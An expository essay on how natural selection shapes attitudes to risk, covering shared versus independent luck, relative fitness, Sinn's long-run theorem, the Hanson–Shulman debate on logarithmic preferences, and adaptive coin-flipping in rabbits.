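Mixing helps most when the safe option gives √5 offspring, the point at which a type whose members all choose alike would do equally well with either option. Heller and Nehama prove that some members should gamble whenever the gamble's arithmetic mean, here 3, is above the sure amount, because the first few gamblers raise the population's average while adding very little variation. Everyone should gamble only if the sure amount is no higher than the gamble's harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal and is here about 1.67. Above that point, a few members who play safe help the type more in bad years than they hurt it in good ones.

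### Preferring a worse gamble

Someone who follows expected utility and prefers option A to option B must also prefer A to any lottery between the two. The best type in this example breaks this rule. If all its members had to choose alike, they should take the shared gamble over the sure 2 offspring, but they do better still if each uses a private lottery that leads to the gamble with probability two thirds and to the sure 2 otherwise. Heller and Nehama point out that no expected-utility function can produce a strict preference for such a lottery over both of its prizes.

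In Robson's model, selection can also favour a more basic violation, a preference for a gamble that is worse for the individual. Suppose one gamble gives everyone 1 offspring or everyone 5, depending on a single coin toss. Another gives each individual 0.99 or 4.99 expected offspring, depending on a separate toss for each. Under the square-root rule, the first gamble provides 1 or 25 units of food, and the second provides 0.98 or 24.90. The second is worse for the individual because the odds are the same and both outcomes are lower. Economists say that the first gamble has first-order stochastic dominance over the second, which means that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given number of offspring, and a better chance of reaching some.

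Selection nevertheless favours the second gamble if each type must take one or the other. Its separate coins give an average of 2.99 offspring in every generation, while the shared gamble has a growth factor of only 2.24. After ten generations, the type with separate coins has multiplied about 57,000-fold, while the other type has multiplied 3,125-fold if its coin lands five heads and five tails. If a type can split its members between the gambles, the best mix puts about 0.75% of them on the shared one, because its average is slightly higher. This raises growth by only about 0.001% per generation.

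The sacrifice can be much larger than 0.01 offspring. Separate gambles on 0.24 or 4.24 offspring would also beat the shared gamble on 1 or 5, so a type in this example could give up about a quarter of its expected offspring to avoid sharing its luck and still take over.

Taking the worse gamble isn't altruism, because it doesn't help anyone else. Robson and Robalino stress that the preferences depend on other people's outcomes even though the model assumes only the success of selfish genes. The choice is irrational only for someone who cares solely about the odds of having a given number of offspring. An extra offspring makes up a larger share of the next generation when others have few, and a measure of success that accounts for this can make the choice consistent with expected utility again.

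### Why selection would build in a utility function

Selection could in principle produce individuals with a fixed response to every situation and no preferences at all. Robson and Robalino use the principal–agent problem, an economic model of delegation, to explain why it might produce a utility function instead. The owner of a firm (the principal) can set a manager's pay but can't observe the conditions the manager (the agent) deals with every day, so the owner rewards good results and leaves the decisions to the manager. In the analogy, which they credit to the economist Ken Binmore, evolution is the principal and the individual is the agent.

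Inherited tastes can reflect the experience of thousands of ancestors. For example, they can make a balanced diet attractive even though its benefits may be too slow or too uncertain for one individual to discover. But they can't reflect where food is plentiful this week, which an individual can learn. An individual can therefore do well by inheriting how much to value each outcome and learning for itself how to get it.

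Robson's formula shows how much local information can increase a type's growth. Suppose that hunting gives an average of 3 offspring in wet years and 1 in dry years, that gathering gives 1 in wet years and 3 in dry years, and that both kinds of year are equally likely. A type that always hunts or always gathers has a growth factor of √3, or about 1.73. A type that hedges, with half its members hunting and half gathering, averages 2 offspring every year, so its growth factor is 2. If all members of a type can see what kind of year it is and choose accordingly, the growth factor is 3.

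The same argument explains why selection wouldn't program individuals to go to particular places for food. In Robson and Robalino's model of diet, a forager divides its time among several foods, each of which it can look for in several places. If the chance of finding each food in each place stayed the same for long enough, selection could program foragers to go to the best places. If these chances change too quickly, the forager does best with an inherited utility function that matches how each diet affects its rate of reproduction, and with the freedom to choose where to look.

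It may seem simpler for individuals to care only about offspring and to learn which foods produce the most. But one lifetime provides too few observations. Robson and Robalino give an example with two options. Option A leads to 2 offspring with probability two thirds and otherwise to 1, while option B has the reverse odds. An individual tries each option once, commits to the one that gave more offspring, and picks at random after a tie. A does better in the trial with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so the individual commits to A only

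4/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 2/3

of the time. Its choice then gives it 14/9, or about 1.56, offspring on average. An individual with an inborn preference for A has 5/3, or about 1.67. The advantage is about 7% per generation, enough to double the ratio of the second type to the first in ten generations.

Robson's *Why would nature give individuals utility functions?* (2001) generalized this argument with a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay in food with unknown odds. A simple rule of thumb that uses a utility function based on expected offspring can find the better machine without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that does best whatever the odds must produce the same choices as if it contained this utility function.

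A utility function can also save effort. An individual with a separate inherited response to every pair of 100 possible meals would need 4,950 responses. If it attached a value to each meal and picked the one with the higher value, it would need only 100 values. Robson compares this with the chess computer Deep Blue, which couldn't calculate most games to the end and so scored positions partly by the pieces left on the board.

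Some evidence suggests that animals and people combine values with learning in this way. In a bandit experiment, great tits gave up some food at first to learn which option was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum. In another experiment that Robson cites, people drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money on average. Healthy people began to avoid the losing decks before they could say why. People with damage to a part of the brain that links emotion to decisions kept choosing the losing decks even after they understood that these were worse. Explicit knowledge of the odds was apparently not enough to guide their choices without a feeling that attached a value to the outcomes.

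In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen argues that this evolutionary story lacks support. He accepts that Robson's reasoning isn't circular, because Robson uses economic theory to predict what selection produces and doesn't assume that individuals already maximize utility. But he finds it hard to believe that human ancestors faced anything like a bandit problem, and notes that Robson gives no evidence that they did. Other theorists have also used new and complex environments to explain the evolution of intelligence, without concluding that intelligent behaviour means maximizing a utility function.

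The great tits make the problem itself more plausible, since any animal that chooses between feeding places faces a similar one. Vromen's doubts about the claim that only one utility function works are harder to answer. That claim holds only if the rule must work for every possible set of odds, but ancestors needed a rule only for the odds they met. A cruder rule might have worked just as well for them.

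A utility function for food can guide an individual through any idiosyncratic gamble, but it doesn't distinguish such gambles from aggregate risks, where others share the outcome. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* uses another evolutionary principal–agent model to argue that inherited values for consumption are not enough to maximize fitness when the environment varies at random. In that model, individuals can maximize fitness if they also give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant, because a single zero is so damaging when growth multiplies over generations.

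## Relative fitness and whether selection favours expected utility

Robson's formula measures how fast a whole type grows, which no individual can see or pursue. The winning type can also be identified from how its members behave. Given what everyone else does, each member acts as if it were maximizing its expected relative fitness, which is its number of offspring relative to the population average.

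### The same optimum from the individual's side

In the earlier choice between a sure 2 offspring and a shared gamble on 1 or 5, the best mix has two thirds of the population gambling and averages 4 offspring in good years and 4/3 in bad ones. The expected relative fitness of each option is then

- gamble: ½ × 5/4 + ½ × 1/(4/3) = 0.625 + 0.375 = 1
- sure 2: ½ × 2/4 + ½ × 2/(4/3) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

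No individual could do better by switching. The table shows what happens with other mixes.

| Share gambling | Average, good years | Average, bad years | Expected relative fitness, gamble | Expected relative fitness, sure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The two methods agree because the growth rate is the average logarithm of the population averages. Each extra gambler adds 3 offspring to the total in a good year and subtracts 1 in a bad year. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so the growth rate changes in proportion to

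½ × 3/(good-year average) − ½ × 1/(bad-year average).

This is the gamble's expected relative fitness minus that of the sure option. The growth rate peaks where the difference is zero.

In the last row of the table, where everyone gambles, the sure option has an expected relative fitness of 1.2, yet a rare type that always took it would die out. Its share of the population would fall to 40% of its former level in a good year and double in a bad one, so it would shrink by 20% over one good year and one bad year. A rare type that took the sure option only a tenth of the time would gain about 3% over the same two years. Expected relative fitness therefore shows which small change in behaviour selection favours, but it identifies the winning type only if types can mix the options in any proportion.

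In 1995, John McNamara proved the general result that a strategy is best if and only if no alternative has an expected relative fitness above 1 in a population that uses the strategy. Two other papers reached the same basic result that year, and one of them, by Patsy Haccou and Yoh Iwasa, showed that the rule also works when individuals have partial information. For example, if everyone sees a sign that the chance of a good year has fallen to 40%, the best share of gamblers also falls to 40%, and both options again have an expected relative fitness of 1.

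In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), Grafen reinterpreted McNamara's theorem and showed that a simple account of individuals as maximizers can work in a randomly varying environment, which biologists had long believed impossible. In this account, individuals maximize their expected contribution to the gene pool of distant generations, measured relative to everyone else's.

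Curry (2001) brought the idea into economics in *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences*, starting from Robson's formula. If individuals care about how many offspring they have relative to the average, each one's best choice depends on what the others choose, so they are playing a game. Curry showed that the game has only one Nash equilibrium, a pattern of choices from which nobody gains by deviating alone, and that selection favours this pattern.

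Orr (2007), in *Absolute Fitness, Relative Fitness, and Utility*, reached essentially the same answer in a different way, while asking where risk aversion arises in the mathematics of selection. In a simple case, a type makes up half the population and its rival always leaves 2 offspring. If the type leaves 4 offspring instead of 2, its relative fitness rises only from 1 to 1.33, because its success also raises the population average. If it leaves 0 instead of 2, its relative fitness falls by more, from 1 to 0.

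### Why offspring are worth more when others have few

Grafen compares an individual that adds one offspring to a population of ten with one that adds 1,000 to a population of a million. The first contributes 10% of the population and the second 0.1%, so the first will probably have far more descendants in the long run. In the best mix, an extra offspring adds three times as much to relative fitness in a bad year (3/4) as in a good one (1/4).

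The cautious members of the population average 2 offspring while the gamblers average 3, so some biologists concluded that the cautious members sacrifice themselves for the good of their type. Grafen replies that they are just as well off, because each offspring they have in a bad year is a larger share of the population.

He also objects to describing individuals as bet-hedgers. Suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely and that each offspring is suited to only one kind of year. One mother divides her effort equally between the two kinds of offspring. Another tosses her own coin to choose one kind and puts all her effort into it. The second mother's number of surviving offspring varies much more, but if many mothers follow her rule, half of them will be right in any year. Neither rule has an advantage in a large population, because the only variation that matters is in the type's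 total number of surviving offspring, which no individual controls.

### The case for non-expected utility

Okasha argues that evolution under shared risk is most closely linked to the rivals of expected utility theory. Most of these rivals weaken the theory's independence axiom, under which someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery with the same odds between B and C. People often violate this axiom in experiments, and Okasha cites experiments in which rats violated it in broadly similar ways.

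Many of the rival theories multiply the utility of each outcome by a decision weight that can differ from its probability. McNamara found that natural selection's criterion has the same form. To get the weights, divide the probability of each kind of year by the population average in that year, then rescale the results to add up to 1. In the best mix, the weights are 25% for good years and 75% for bad ones. With these weights the gamble averages

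0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2,

the same as the sure option. Individuals that simply count offspring would therefore make the right choice if they acted as though three years in four were bad.

Okasha adds that an individual's own odds aren't enough to rank gambles, because the ranking also depends on how far luck is shared. No utility function of the individual's own number of offspring can account for this.

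Curry and Grafen reply that expected utility holds once outcomes include how others fare. Robson treats "5 offspring" as a single outcome, whereas Curry distinguishes 5 offspring in a year when others average 4 from 5 in a year when they average 4/3. Dividing by the others' average gives values of 1.25 and 3.75, which the individual averages using the true probabilities.

This also explains the preference for a gamble that looks worse. If everyone else takes the shared gamble on 1 or 5, joining them always gives a relative fitness of 1. A separate coin toss for 0.99 or 4.99 gives a relative fitness of about 0.20, 0.99, 1.00 or 4.99 with equal probability, an average of 1.79. The separate gamble therefore isn't dominated in relative fitness.

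Okasha accepts that the two positions don't contradict each other, since they define outcomes differently. But a theorist with enough freedom to redefine outcomes could make almost any choice consistent with expected utility. Curry's version avoids this problem because the theory specifies in advance how others' results count towards an outcome.

### The common ratio effect as a test

Many people prefer a sure prize to a larger, risky one, but switch to the larger one when both chances of winning fall by the same factor. This common ratio effect violates the independence axiom if the prizes are the only outcomes that matter.

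Selection can produce the same switch. In one example, everyone has 1 offspring regardless of what they choose. Option A adds 2 for certain, and option B adds 5 if a shared coin lands heads. The best share of individuals choosing B is then a quarter. If each individual instead has only a one in ten chance of collecting what it chose, with a separate draw for each, the choice is between a 10% chance of 2 extra offspring and an overall 5% chance of 5. Those who choose A average 1.2 offspring, while those who choose B average 1.5 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The best share choosing B rises to 100%, because the separate draws average out across the population and leave much less shared risk.

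This type violates the independence axiom on Okasha's reading but not on Curry's, because on Curry's the prizes have changed. A winner with B has 6 offspring in both cases, but that is 1.6 times the population average in the first and 4 times the average in the second. Both readings predict the same behaviour, so we can't use the common ratio effect to choose between them.

It can test the evolutionary explanation, which works only if B's coin is shared and each individual has a separate chance of collecting. If one draw decided whether the whole population collected, the best share for B would stay at a quarter. If everyone had a separate coin, all should choose B in both cases. Laboratory lotteries usually have a separate draw for each participant, so the model predicts no switch there unless people treat their own luck as shared. Okasha leaves open whether evolution can explain the violations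 that experimenters find. *An evolutionary explanation of the Allais paradox* (2022) derives the common ratio effect from a different goal, minimizing the chance that a lineage eventually dies out, so the effect is weak evidence for a history of shared risk.

### Correlation aversion

Maximizing expected relative fitness implies correlation aversion, a dislike of doing well or badly at the same time as everyone else. The table shows the value to one individual of a gamble with equal chances of 1 or 5 offspring when the rest of the population is in the best mix.

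| The individual's luck | Expected relative fitness | Equally good sure number of offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Same as everyone else's | 1.0 | 2 |
| Independent | 1.5 | 3 |
| Opposite to everyone else's | 2.0 | 4 |

The individual's odds are the same in every row, but the gamble is worth twice as much when it succeeds in bad years as in good ones.

The last row also shows a limit to Okasha's analogy. The pessimistic weights in *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* belong to rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the individual's possible outcomes, so a pessimist gives extra weight to its own worst results. McNamara's weights instead give extra weight to years in which the population does badly. If an individual does best when others do badly, its best result gets extra weight, and a rank-dependent pessimist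 would undervalue the gamble.

Caring about others' results leads to correlation aversion only if an extra unit of one's own matters less when others have plenty. Someone who cares only about the average gap between their own result and everyone else's will be indifferent to correlation, since it doesn't change that average. Someone who mainly fears falling behind will prefer their luck to be correlated with everyone else's.

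### Could ancestors have known the average?

Heller and Nehama object that individuals would need to know how the whole population behaves, which is implausible for most of the evolutionary past. Okasha thinks most organisms probably cannot track relative fitness. Evolution solved a similar problem by making people care about their relatives, but relatives are much easier to track than a population average. Okasha concludes that selection may instead have produced creatures that care about their own offspring, or about things like food and sex, and that we should then expect violations of expected utility.

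The objection is weaker when the same gamble recurs for many generations. Cohen's seeds don't detect how many other seeds germinate, yet selection can adjust the fraction that germinate. For new gambles, individuals need a more general rule. Heller and Nehama propose that individuals have different fixed degrees of risk aversion towards shared gambles. The least cautious individuals value a gamble at its arithmetic mean, and the most cautious value it at its harmonic mean. On the standard scale of relative risk aversion, their levels are 0 and 2 respectively, and valuing a gamble at its geometric mean corresponds to 1.

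If the population is spread evenly along this scale, about 67% will choose the gamble on 1 or 5 over a sure 2, very close to the ideal two thirds. Nobody needs to know what others are doing. In a simulation of 10.7 million varied choices, this rule lost 0.14% of the best possible growth factor. The loss was 2.1% when everyone valued gambles at their geometric mean and 7.7% when everyone used the arithmetic mean. Heller and Nehama suggest that the benefit of a more exact rule would not justify the extra brainpower it required.

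Individuals would still have to recognize which risks are shared, because the rule requires them to ignore variation in offspring that comes from separate luck. They might do this by fearing certain dangers, such as drought or epidemics, more than the average number of deaths would justify. *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’* models a trade-off between deaths that strike individuals separately and deaths that strike many at once, and shows that the two affect selection differently. A disaster that kills 90% of a type once in 100 generations kills an average of 0.9% per generation, but it slows long-run growth as much as a 2.3% risk of death that individuals face separately in every generation. Selection would therefore favour individuals that fear the disaster about two and a half times as much as its average death rate suggests.

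An individual could also compare itself with its neighbours instead of the whole population, but this can mislead it if its type lives in many bands whose good and bad seasons even out. Suppose good and bad seasons are equally likely, and members of a band average 4 offspring in good seasons and 2 in bad ones. A gamble that yields 5 offspring in the band's good seasons and 1 in its bad ones is worth 3 sure offspring to the type, but a member that compares itself only with the rest of its band would value it at 2.33.

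## The dispute over what selection favours in the long run

Suppose every member of a cautious type always has 100 offspring. In each generation, members of a gambling type either all have 1 or all have 1,000, depending on a single fair coin toss. The computer engineer Wei Dai used this example, with 3,000 generations, in the comments on a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, *Evolved Desires* (Hanson, 2008). The gamble gives 500.5 offspring on average, so the gamblers have a far larger expected population at the end. But its geometric mean is only √(1 × 1,000), or about 32, so the cautious type is almost certain to have the larger actual population.

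| Generations | Expected size of gamblers relative to cautious type | Typical relative size | Chance that gamblers are more numerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million | 1/100,000 | 17% |
| 100 | 10^70 | 10^−50 | 0.04% |
| 3,000 | 10^2,098 | 10^−1,500 | below 10^−75 |

People who accept all these numbers have still disagreed about which type selection favours, and about what that implies for the distant future.

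### Sinn's proof

Sinn and Weichenrieder (1993) argued from the law of large numbers that selection favours individuals who maximize the expected logarithm of their number of offspring. Sinn (2003) published a proof in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*. He distinguishes two properties a preference can have. It has a higher selective quality than another if the population that holds it is almost certain to be larger in the long run. It is selectively dominant if every other population almost certainly shrinks towards nothing relative to the one that holds it. Work on repeated investment had already established the first property. The second is stronger, because a population that always stayed 1% larger than its rival would never displace that rival.

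The model has two populations, A and B, that choose from the same gambles. All members of a population choose alike and have the same luck. Luck in one generation is independent of luck in the next, and no gamble can leave a population without offspring. A always takes the gamble with the highest expected logarithm, while B follows some other rule. Let D be the logarithm of A's number of offspring per parent minus the logarithm of B's. The proof needs two conditions:

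- the average of D is at least γ + ε in every generation, where γ and ε are positive constants that can be as small as we like
- the variance of D never exceeds some constant δ

Sinn states the second condition for the numbers of offspring themselves, but the proof requires it for their logarithms.

Let c be the logarithm of A's initial size minus that of B's. After T generations, the logarithm of A's size relative to B's is c plus the sum of T values of D. Subtract εT from this and call the result X. The average of X is at least γT + c, which eventually becomes positive even if B started out much larger. Because the generations are independent, their variances add up, so the variance of X is at most δT. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can fall far from its average, then gives

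P(X ≤ 0) ≤ δT/(γT + c)².

The numerator grows with T and the denominator with T², so the probability goes to zero. X is zero or less exactly when B is at least e^(−εT) times as large as A, so the chance that B remains above even this shrinking fraction of A goes to zero.

In Dai's example, with logarithms to base 10, D is 2 when the gamblers lose and −1 when they win. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance 2.25. If the two types start out equal and ε is 0.1, then γ is 0.4, and after 3,000 generations the limit is

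2.25 × 3,000/(0.4 × 3,000)² ≈ 0.5%.

So the chance that there is at least one gambler for every 10^300 cautious individuals is at most 0.5%. The true chance is far smaller. Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound, but it applies whatever the shape of the gamble's distribution.

The proof covers only one late generation at a time. Under the same conditions, the strong law of large numbers gives the stronger result that, with probability one, B's relative size goes to zero and never recovers. The decline can take a long time when the options are similar. In the earlier choice between a sure 2 offspring and a shared gamble on 1 or 5, the gamblers have the higher growth factor, but they have only an 84% chance of being more numerous after 50 generations and a 97% chance after 200.

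The theorem also applies only to types whose members all make the same choice. In Dai's example, a type does best if about 45% of its members gamble. Its members then average about 505 offspring each in good generations and 56 in bad ones, so its growth factor is about 167, and it would displace the cautious type as surely as the cautious type displaces the gamblers. Sinn's conclusion that evolved creatures should satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory follows in a model with only aggregate risk and no mixing of choices within a type, but not in Robson's more general model.

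Sinn agrees that individuals can be close to risk neutral about independent risks when many others carry the same genes. He suggests that this may help explain why people leave so many personal risks uninsured. People would mainly want insurance against correlated risks, which are the hardest for insurers to cover. He offers this idea as an addition to economists' usual explanation for missing insurance markets, which is that customers know more about their own risks than insurers do.

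### Two meanings of "selected for"

The argument for the gamblers is that their expected population is larger. Sinn shows that the type with the highest average number of offspring always wins by this standard, but gives the result little weight because the distribution of population sizes is so skewed. In Dai's example, 99.9% of the gamblers' expected population comes from sequences with at most nine losses in 3,000 tosses, and the chance of such a sequence is below 1 in 10^877.

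Dai compared the two standards to two ways of picking a creature at random. One way is to pick a possible history according to its probability, then pick a creature alive at the end of it. That creature will almost certainly be of the cautious type. The other way is to pick from the creatures in all possible histories at once, so histories with more creatures count for more. A creature picked this way will almost certainly be a gambler. Hanson agreed that creatures that maximize expected numbers would have the most descendants on average, but saw little reason to expect selection to produce them.

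Hanson and Sinn have the better standard for predicting what will be alive, because selection takes place within a single history. The gamblers are unlikely to survive 3,000 generations, however large their expected population. The expected number matters to someone who is deciding what to do and values every additional descendant equally.

Investors can make the same distinction. Samuelson (1979), in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*, concedes that someone who maximizes the average logarithm of wealth will end up richer than he does, with a probability that approaches certainty in the long run. He still prefers to follow his own taste for risk, since a rule's long-run success does not oblige anyone to want what it maximizes.

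### Hanson and Shulman on future lineages

Since the 1990s, Hanson had used these results to forecast the values of future generations. In *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing-list message of 15 April 1997, Hanson (1997) cited a 1992 paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, which found that asexual reproduction selects for investors with logarithmic utility, great patience and accurate beliefs. He expected asexual reproduction to win out as people found other ways to exchange information, so he predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". Later that day, he added that, according to Robson's 1996 model, this strong risk aversion should apply only to shared risks. He thought this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse.

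Hanson returned to the subject in *Evolved Desires*, a post he wrote during a long online debate about artificial intelligence with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) dates the post to 5 December 2008. In it, Hanson considers a future in which many powers compete, and uses selection to predict what the survivors will want. He expects them to be terrified of global catastrophe, mildly concerned about car accidents and indifferent to contests within their own lineage. Citing Sinn, he expects them to have logarithmic preferences about the success of the lineage as a whole.

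*Evolved Desires* quotes an opposing view from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and its risks. Shulman expected a lineage's utility to be nearly linear in the share of accessible resources it ends up controlling. A 1% chance of controlling everything would then be as good as an equal division with 99 other lineages. Suppose a lineage can go to war for everything with a 1% chance of winning, and will keep 0.01% if it loses. With linear preferences, the war is worth as much as a sure share of 1.01%. With logarithmic preferences, it is worth only about 0.011%, so the lineage would accept almost any peaceful division.

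Shulman objected that the proof relies on infinitely many gambles, each with some risk of extinction, whereas the future has a finite number of gambles and a finite prize. This is a fair objection to one of Sinn's arguments, that a population with a fixed risk of extinction in every generation will eventually die out. But the main theorem excludes extinction, and the gamblers in Dai's example lose even though they always have at least one offspring each. The theorem is also useful over finite periods, since in that example the gamblers' chance of being ahead falls to 17% after ten generations.

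Hanson replied that a battle for the solar system would be only one of many events over the next trillion years that could wipe out a lineage. Even if it were the last such event, he argued, selection could not have prepared anyone for it, because there had been no earlier final battles to eliminate creatures with the wrong attitude to risk. He thought an intelligent being that inferred its long-term preferences from its short-term ones would most naturally extend the logarithm to every timescale.

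Shulman's answer, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, was that creatures with foresight don't need such a history. If they care directly about total success, they can work out which attitude to risk serves it best, and change it at once when conditions change. This is a strong reply for creatures that plan, but it doesn't show that their final goal must be linear. Hanson made that point, and denied that anyone had proved that selection favours creatures who maximize their expected number of descendants.

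### Do most final goals lead to logarithmic choices?

Hanson also made a more ambitious claim. Even if creatures care only about the distant future, he argued, a long series of gambles will make almost all of them treat each gamble logarithmically. In his notation, r₁, r₂ and so on are the factors by which a lineage grows in each period, U is its utility for the final result, and u is its utility for growth in one period. He wrote

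U(r₁ × r₂ × … ) = u(r₁) + u(r₂) + …

and stated that for most choices of U, u approaches a logarithm as the number of periods grows. In the comments he explicitly included linear preferences.

Read literally, the equation works only if U is logarithmic, because no other utility function turns every product into a sum. If U is linear, doubling one factor doubles the left side, however large it is, but adds only a fixed amount to the right. Dai raised this problem and asked whether the formula was missing an average.

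The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so a creature with linear preferences should choose the gamble with the highest average in every period. With 3,000 periods to go, it should still prefer a gamble between 1 and 1,000 offspring to a sure 100. The same reasoning applies if U is a power of the final number, such as its square root. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so the creature should maximize the average square root in each period, however many periods remain.

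| Final preference | Sure number of offspring as good as the gamble | Choice in every period |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 500.5 | gamble |
| Square root | 266 | gamble |
| Cube root | 166 | gamble |
| Sixth root | 81 | sure 100 |
| Logarithm | 32 | sure 100 |

In this example, any power above about 0.21 leads to choosing the gamble. Hanson's claim therefore fails for a family of ordinary preferences, including some quite cautious ones.

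The failure helps his forecast. Yudkowsky had accepted that linear creatures would act logarithmically when many multiplying gambles lay ahead, and objected that selection could then give logarithmic creatures no advantage, since the two would behave identically. But linear creatures don't act logarithmically here. They gamble in every period and almost certainly become a vanishing fraction of the population, so selection can favour logarithmic creatures over them.

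Shulman's lineage wants a share of a fixed stock, so it differs slightly from the linear creature in the table, which wants an unlimited number of descendants. Suppose a cautious lineage and a rival start out equal, face Dai's two options for 3,000 periods, and then divide the stock in proportion to their numbers. If the rival gambles in every period, its expected share is almost zero.

A rival with foresight could do better by gambling only until it is ten times as large as the cautious lineage, and then playing safe. Each win multiplies its relative size by 10 and each loss divides it by 100. If p is the chance of ever gaining a factor of ten, then p = ½ + ½p³, because after a loss the rival needs three such gains, so p is about 0.62. If it succeeds, the rival holds 10/11 of the stock, which makes its expected share about 56%. In the other 38% of histories it almost disappears. Sinn's theorem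 doesn't rule out this strategy, because the rival stops making the worse choice once it is ahead.

The advantage disappears if the other lineage uses the best mix, with 45% of its members gambling. Both options then leave the rival's relative size unchanged on average. Because further increases in relative size add less and less to the rival's share of the stock, no plan for when to gamble and when to stop can raise its expected share above one half. The rival does best by copying the mix. So when a long series of shared gambles decides how a finite prize is divided, and competitors already maximize long-run growth, even a creature that cares linearly about its share should choose as Hanson predicted.

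The advantage of logarithmic preferences still depends on gambles that multiply a lineage's size. Yudkowsky gave the example of a small lineage that hands over 10% of its resources now in return for a promise that someone will recreate its members in a billion years. If creatures can make such contracts, those that want a larger lineage might use them to get one, and logarithmic preferences might have no advantage. Hanson agreed that one could analyse such worlds, but said that nobody had yet done so and that the world so far had been "pretty multiplicative".

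### Large populations spread their risks

Dai accepted Sinn's mathematics but questioned whether the model describes real risks. If the gamblers shared a coin in odd generations and had separate coins in even ones, selection would favour creatures that maximize the expected logarithm in odd generations and the plain average in even ones. Since real risks don't alternate so neatly, creatures would need a utility function that changed with their estimate of how much each risk was shared. Dai thought this stretched the idea of a utility function too far, and preferred to describe selection as favouring strategies.

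A more damaging objection was that luck becomes less widely shared as a population grows. Sinn's model gives every member of a population the same luck, however numerous they become, but real populations spread to new places and take up different ways of life as they grow. Dai imagined a population that splits in two whenever it reaches a certain size, with each half then having its own luck. The reason for caution then disappears, as it does for foragers spread over many bands.

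In Dai's example, the gamblers can outgrow those who take the sure option by spreading across just two regions. If they divide themselves evenly between the regions in every generation, and each region has its own coin, their growth factor rises from 32 to about 126, compared with 100 for the sure option. With ten regions it is about 470. The gamblers must keep redistributing themselves, because two groups that separate permanently each grow by a factor of only 32 in the long run.

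Hanson replied that any risk can be divided into a correlated and an uncorrelated part, and that creatures can treat the two differently. Everyone agreed that creatures should be nearly risk neutral about the uncorrelated part, so it was natural to study the correlated part with a model of fully correlated risk. This answers the complaint about the model, but it does not settle how much correlated risk is left once a lineage has spread out. If very little is left, logarithmic preferences are still correct for that risk but rarely matter.

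Dai believed that very little shared risk was left in the human past. Dai could think only of events like a supernova or an asteroid strike large enough to cause global extinction, and caution would not have helped against those. This is too strong as a general claim about living things. Desert annuals seem to hedge against dry years, which are far from global catastrophes, and the drought and epidemics of *Emutai* devastated the Maasai. To count as shared, a risk only has to cover most of the places where a type lives for long enough to affect its growth. How often human ancestors faced such risks is an empirical question, and neither Dai nor Hanson had data on it.

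### Garrabrant's tentative argument

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has used the long-run argument to defend what he calls geometric rationality, which roughly means choosing the option with the highest geometric mean rather than the highest arithmetic mean. Given enough time, people who follow the Kelly criterion will almost certainly end up with nearly all the money, so one might expect natural selection to favour the same way of choosing. Garrabrant sees support for this in people's aversion to risk and in probability matching, the habit of choosing each option as often as it turns out to be right. He calls the case far from sound, prefers to treat the idea as an empirical hypothesis, and says he has not looked deeply into the data.

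He also recognizes that the usual case for Kelly betting is weaker when few rounds remain, which is similar to Shulman's point about a final prize. But he warns against abandoning the strategy in the last round, because people have practised it all their lives and may have evolved to use it, so they are probably better at it than at the alternative.

People's aversion to risk is weak evidence that the aversion evolved, because diminishing returns alone could produce it. Selection favours the geometric mean only when risks are shared, so a habit of valuing private bets at their geometric mean would be a mistake unless the number of offspring happened to depend on money in a way that justified it.

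## Probability matching and mixed populations

Probability matching, which Garrabrant counts as support for the geometric mean, looks like a mistake in the laboratory. Suppose one of two lights comes on 70% of the time and the other 30%, in random order. Someone who always predicts the more frequent light is right 70% of the time. Someone who matches the probabilities, predicting that light 70% of the time and the other 30%, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But when a whole population shares the same outcome, a type can do best if its members divide between the options in proportion to the probabilities.

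### Coin-flipping rabbits

In 1982, William Cooper and Robert Kaplan proposed that selection can favour leaving some traits to chance, which they called adaptive coin-flipping. Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, explains the idea with rabbits whose winter coats are either white or dark. Snowy and snowless winters are equally likely, and the rabbits can't predict them. White rabbits triple in number in a snowy winter and only maintain their numbers in a snowless one, while dark rabbits do the reverse. Over five winters of each kind, an all-white or all-dark population grows 243-fold (3^5). A population that starts every winter half white and half dark doubles each year, so it grows 1,024-fold (2^10).

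The mix is hard to maintain. If rabbits always had offspring of their own colour, an evenly mixed population would be 75% white after one snowy winter and 90% white after two. After all ten winters, each colour would have grown 243-fold, so the population would have gained nothing from being mixed. In Cooper and Kaplan's solution, genes set only the odds of each colour, and chance decides the colour of each rabbit. White and dark parents then have the same mix of offspring, so the population is half white again by the next winter.

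Mixing can help even if one option is worse. If dark rabbits only double in snowless winters, an all-dark population grows 32-fold over the ten winters and an all-white one grows 243-fold, but a population with 25% dark rabbits grows 298-fold. Cooper describes the dark rabbits as altruists because they multiply by 1.5 on average, compared with 2 for the white ones. Grafen's reply about cautious individuals applies here too. The mixed population multiplies by 2.5 in snowy winters and 1.25 in snowless ones, so both colours have an expected relative fitness of 1.

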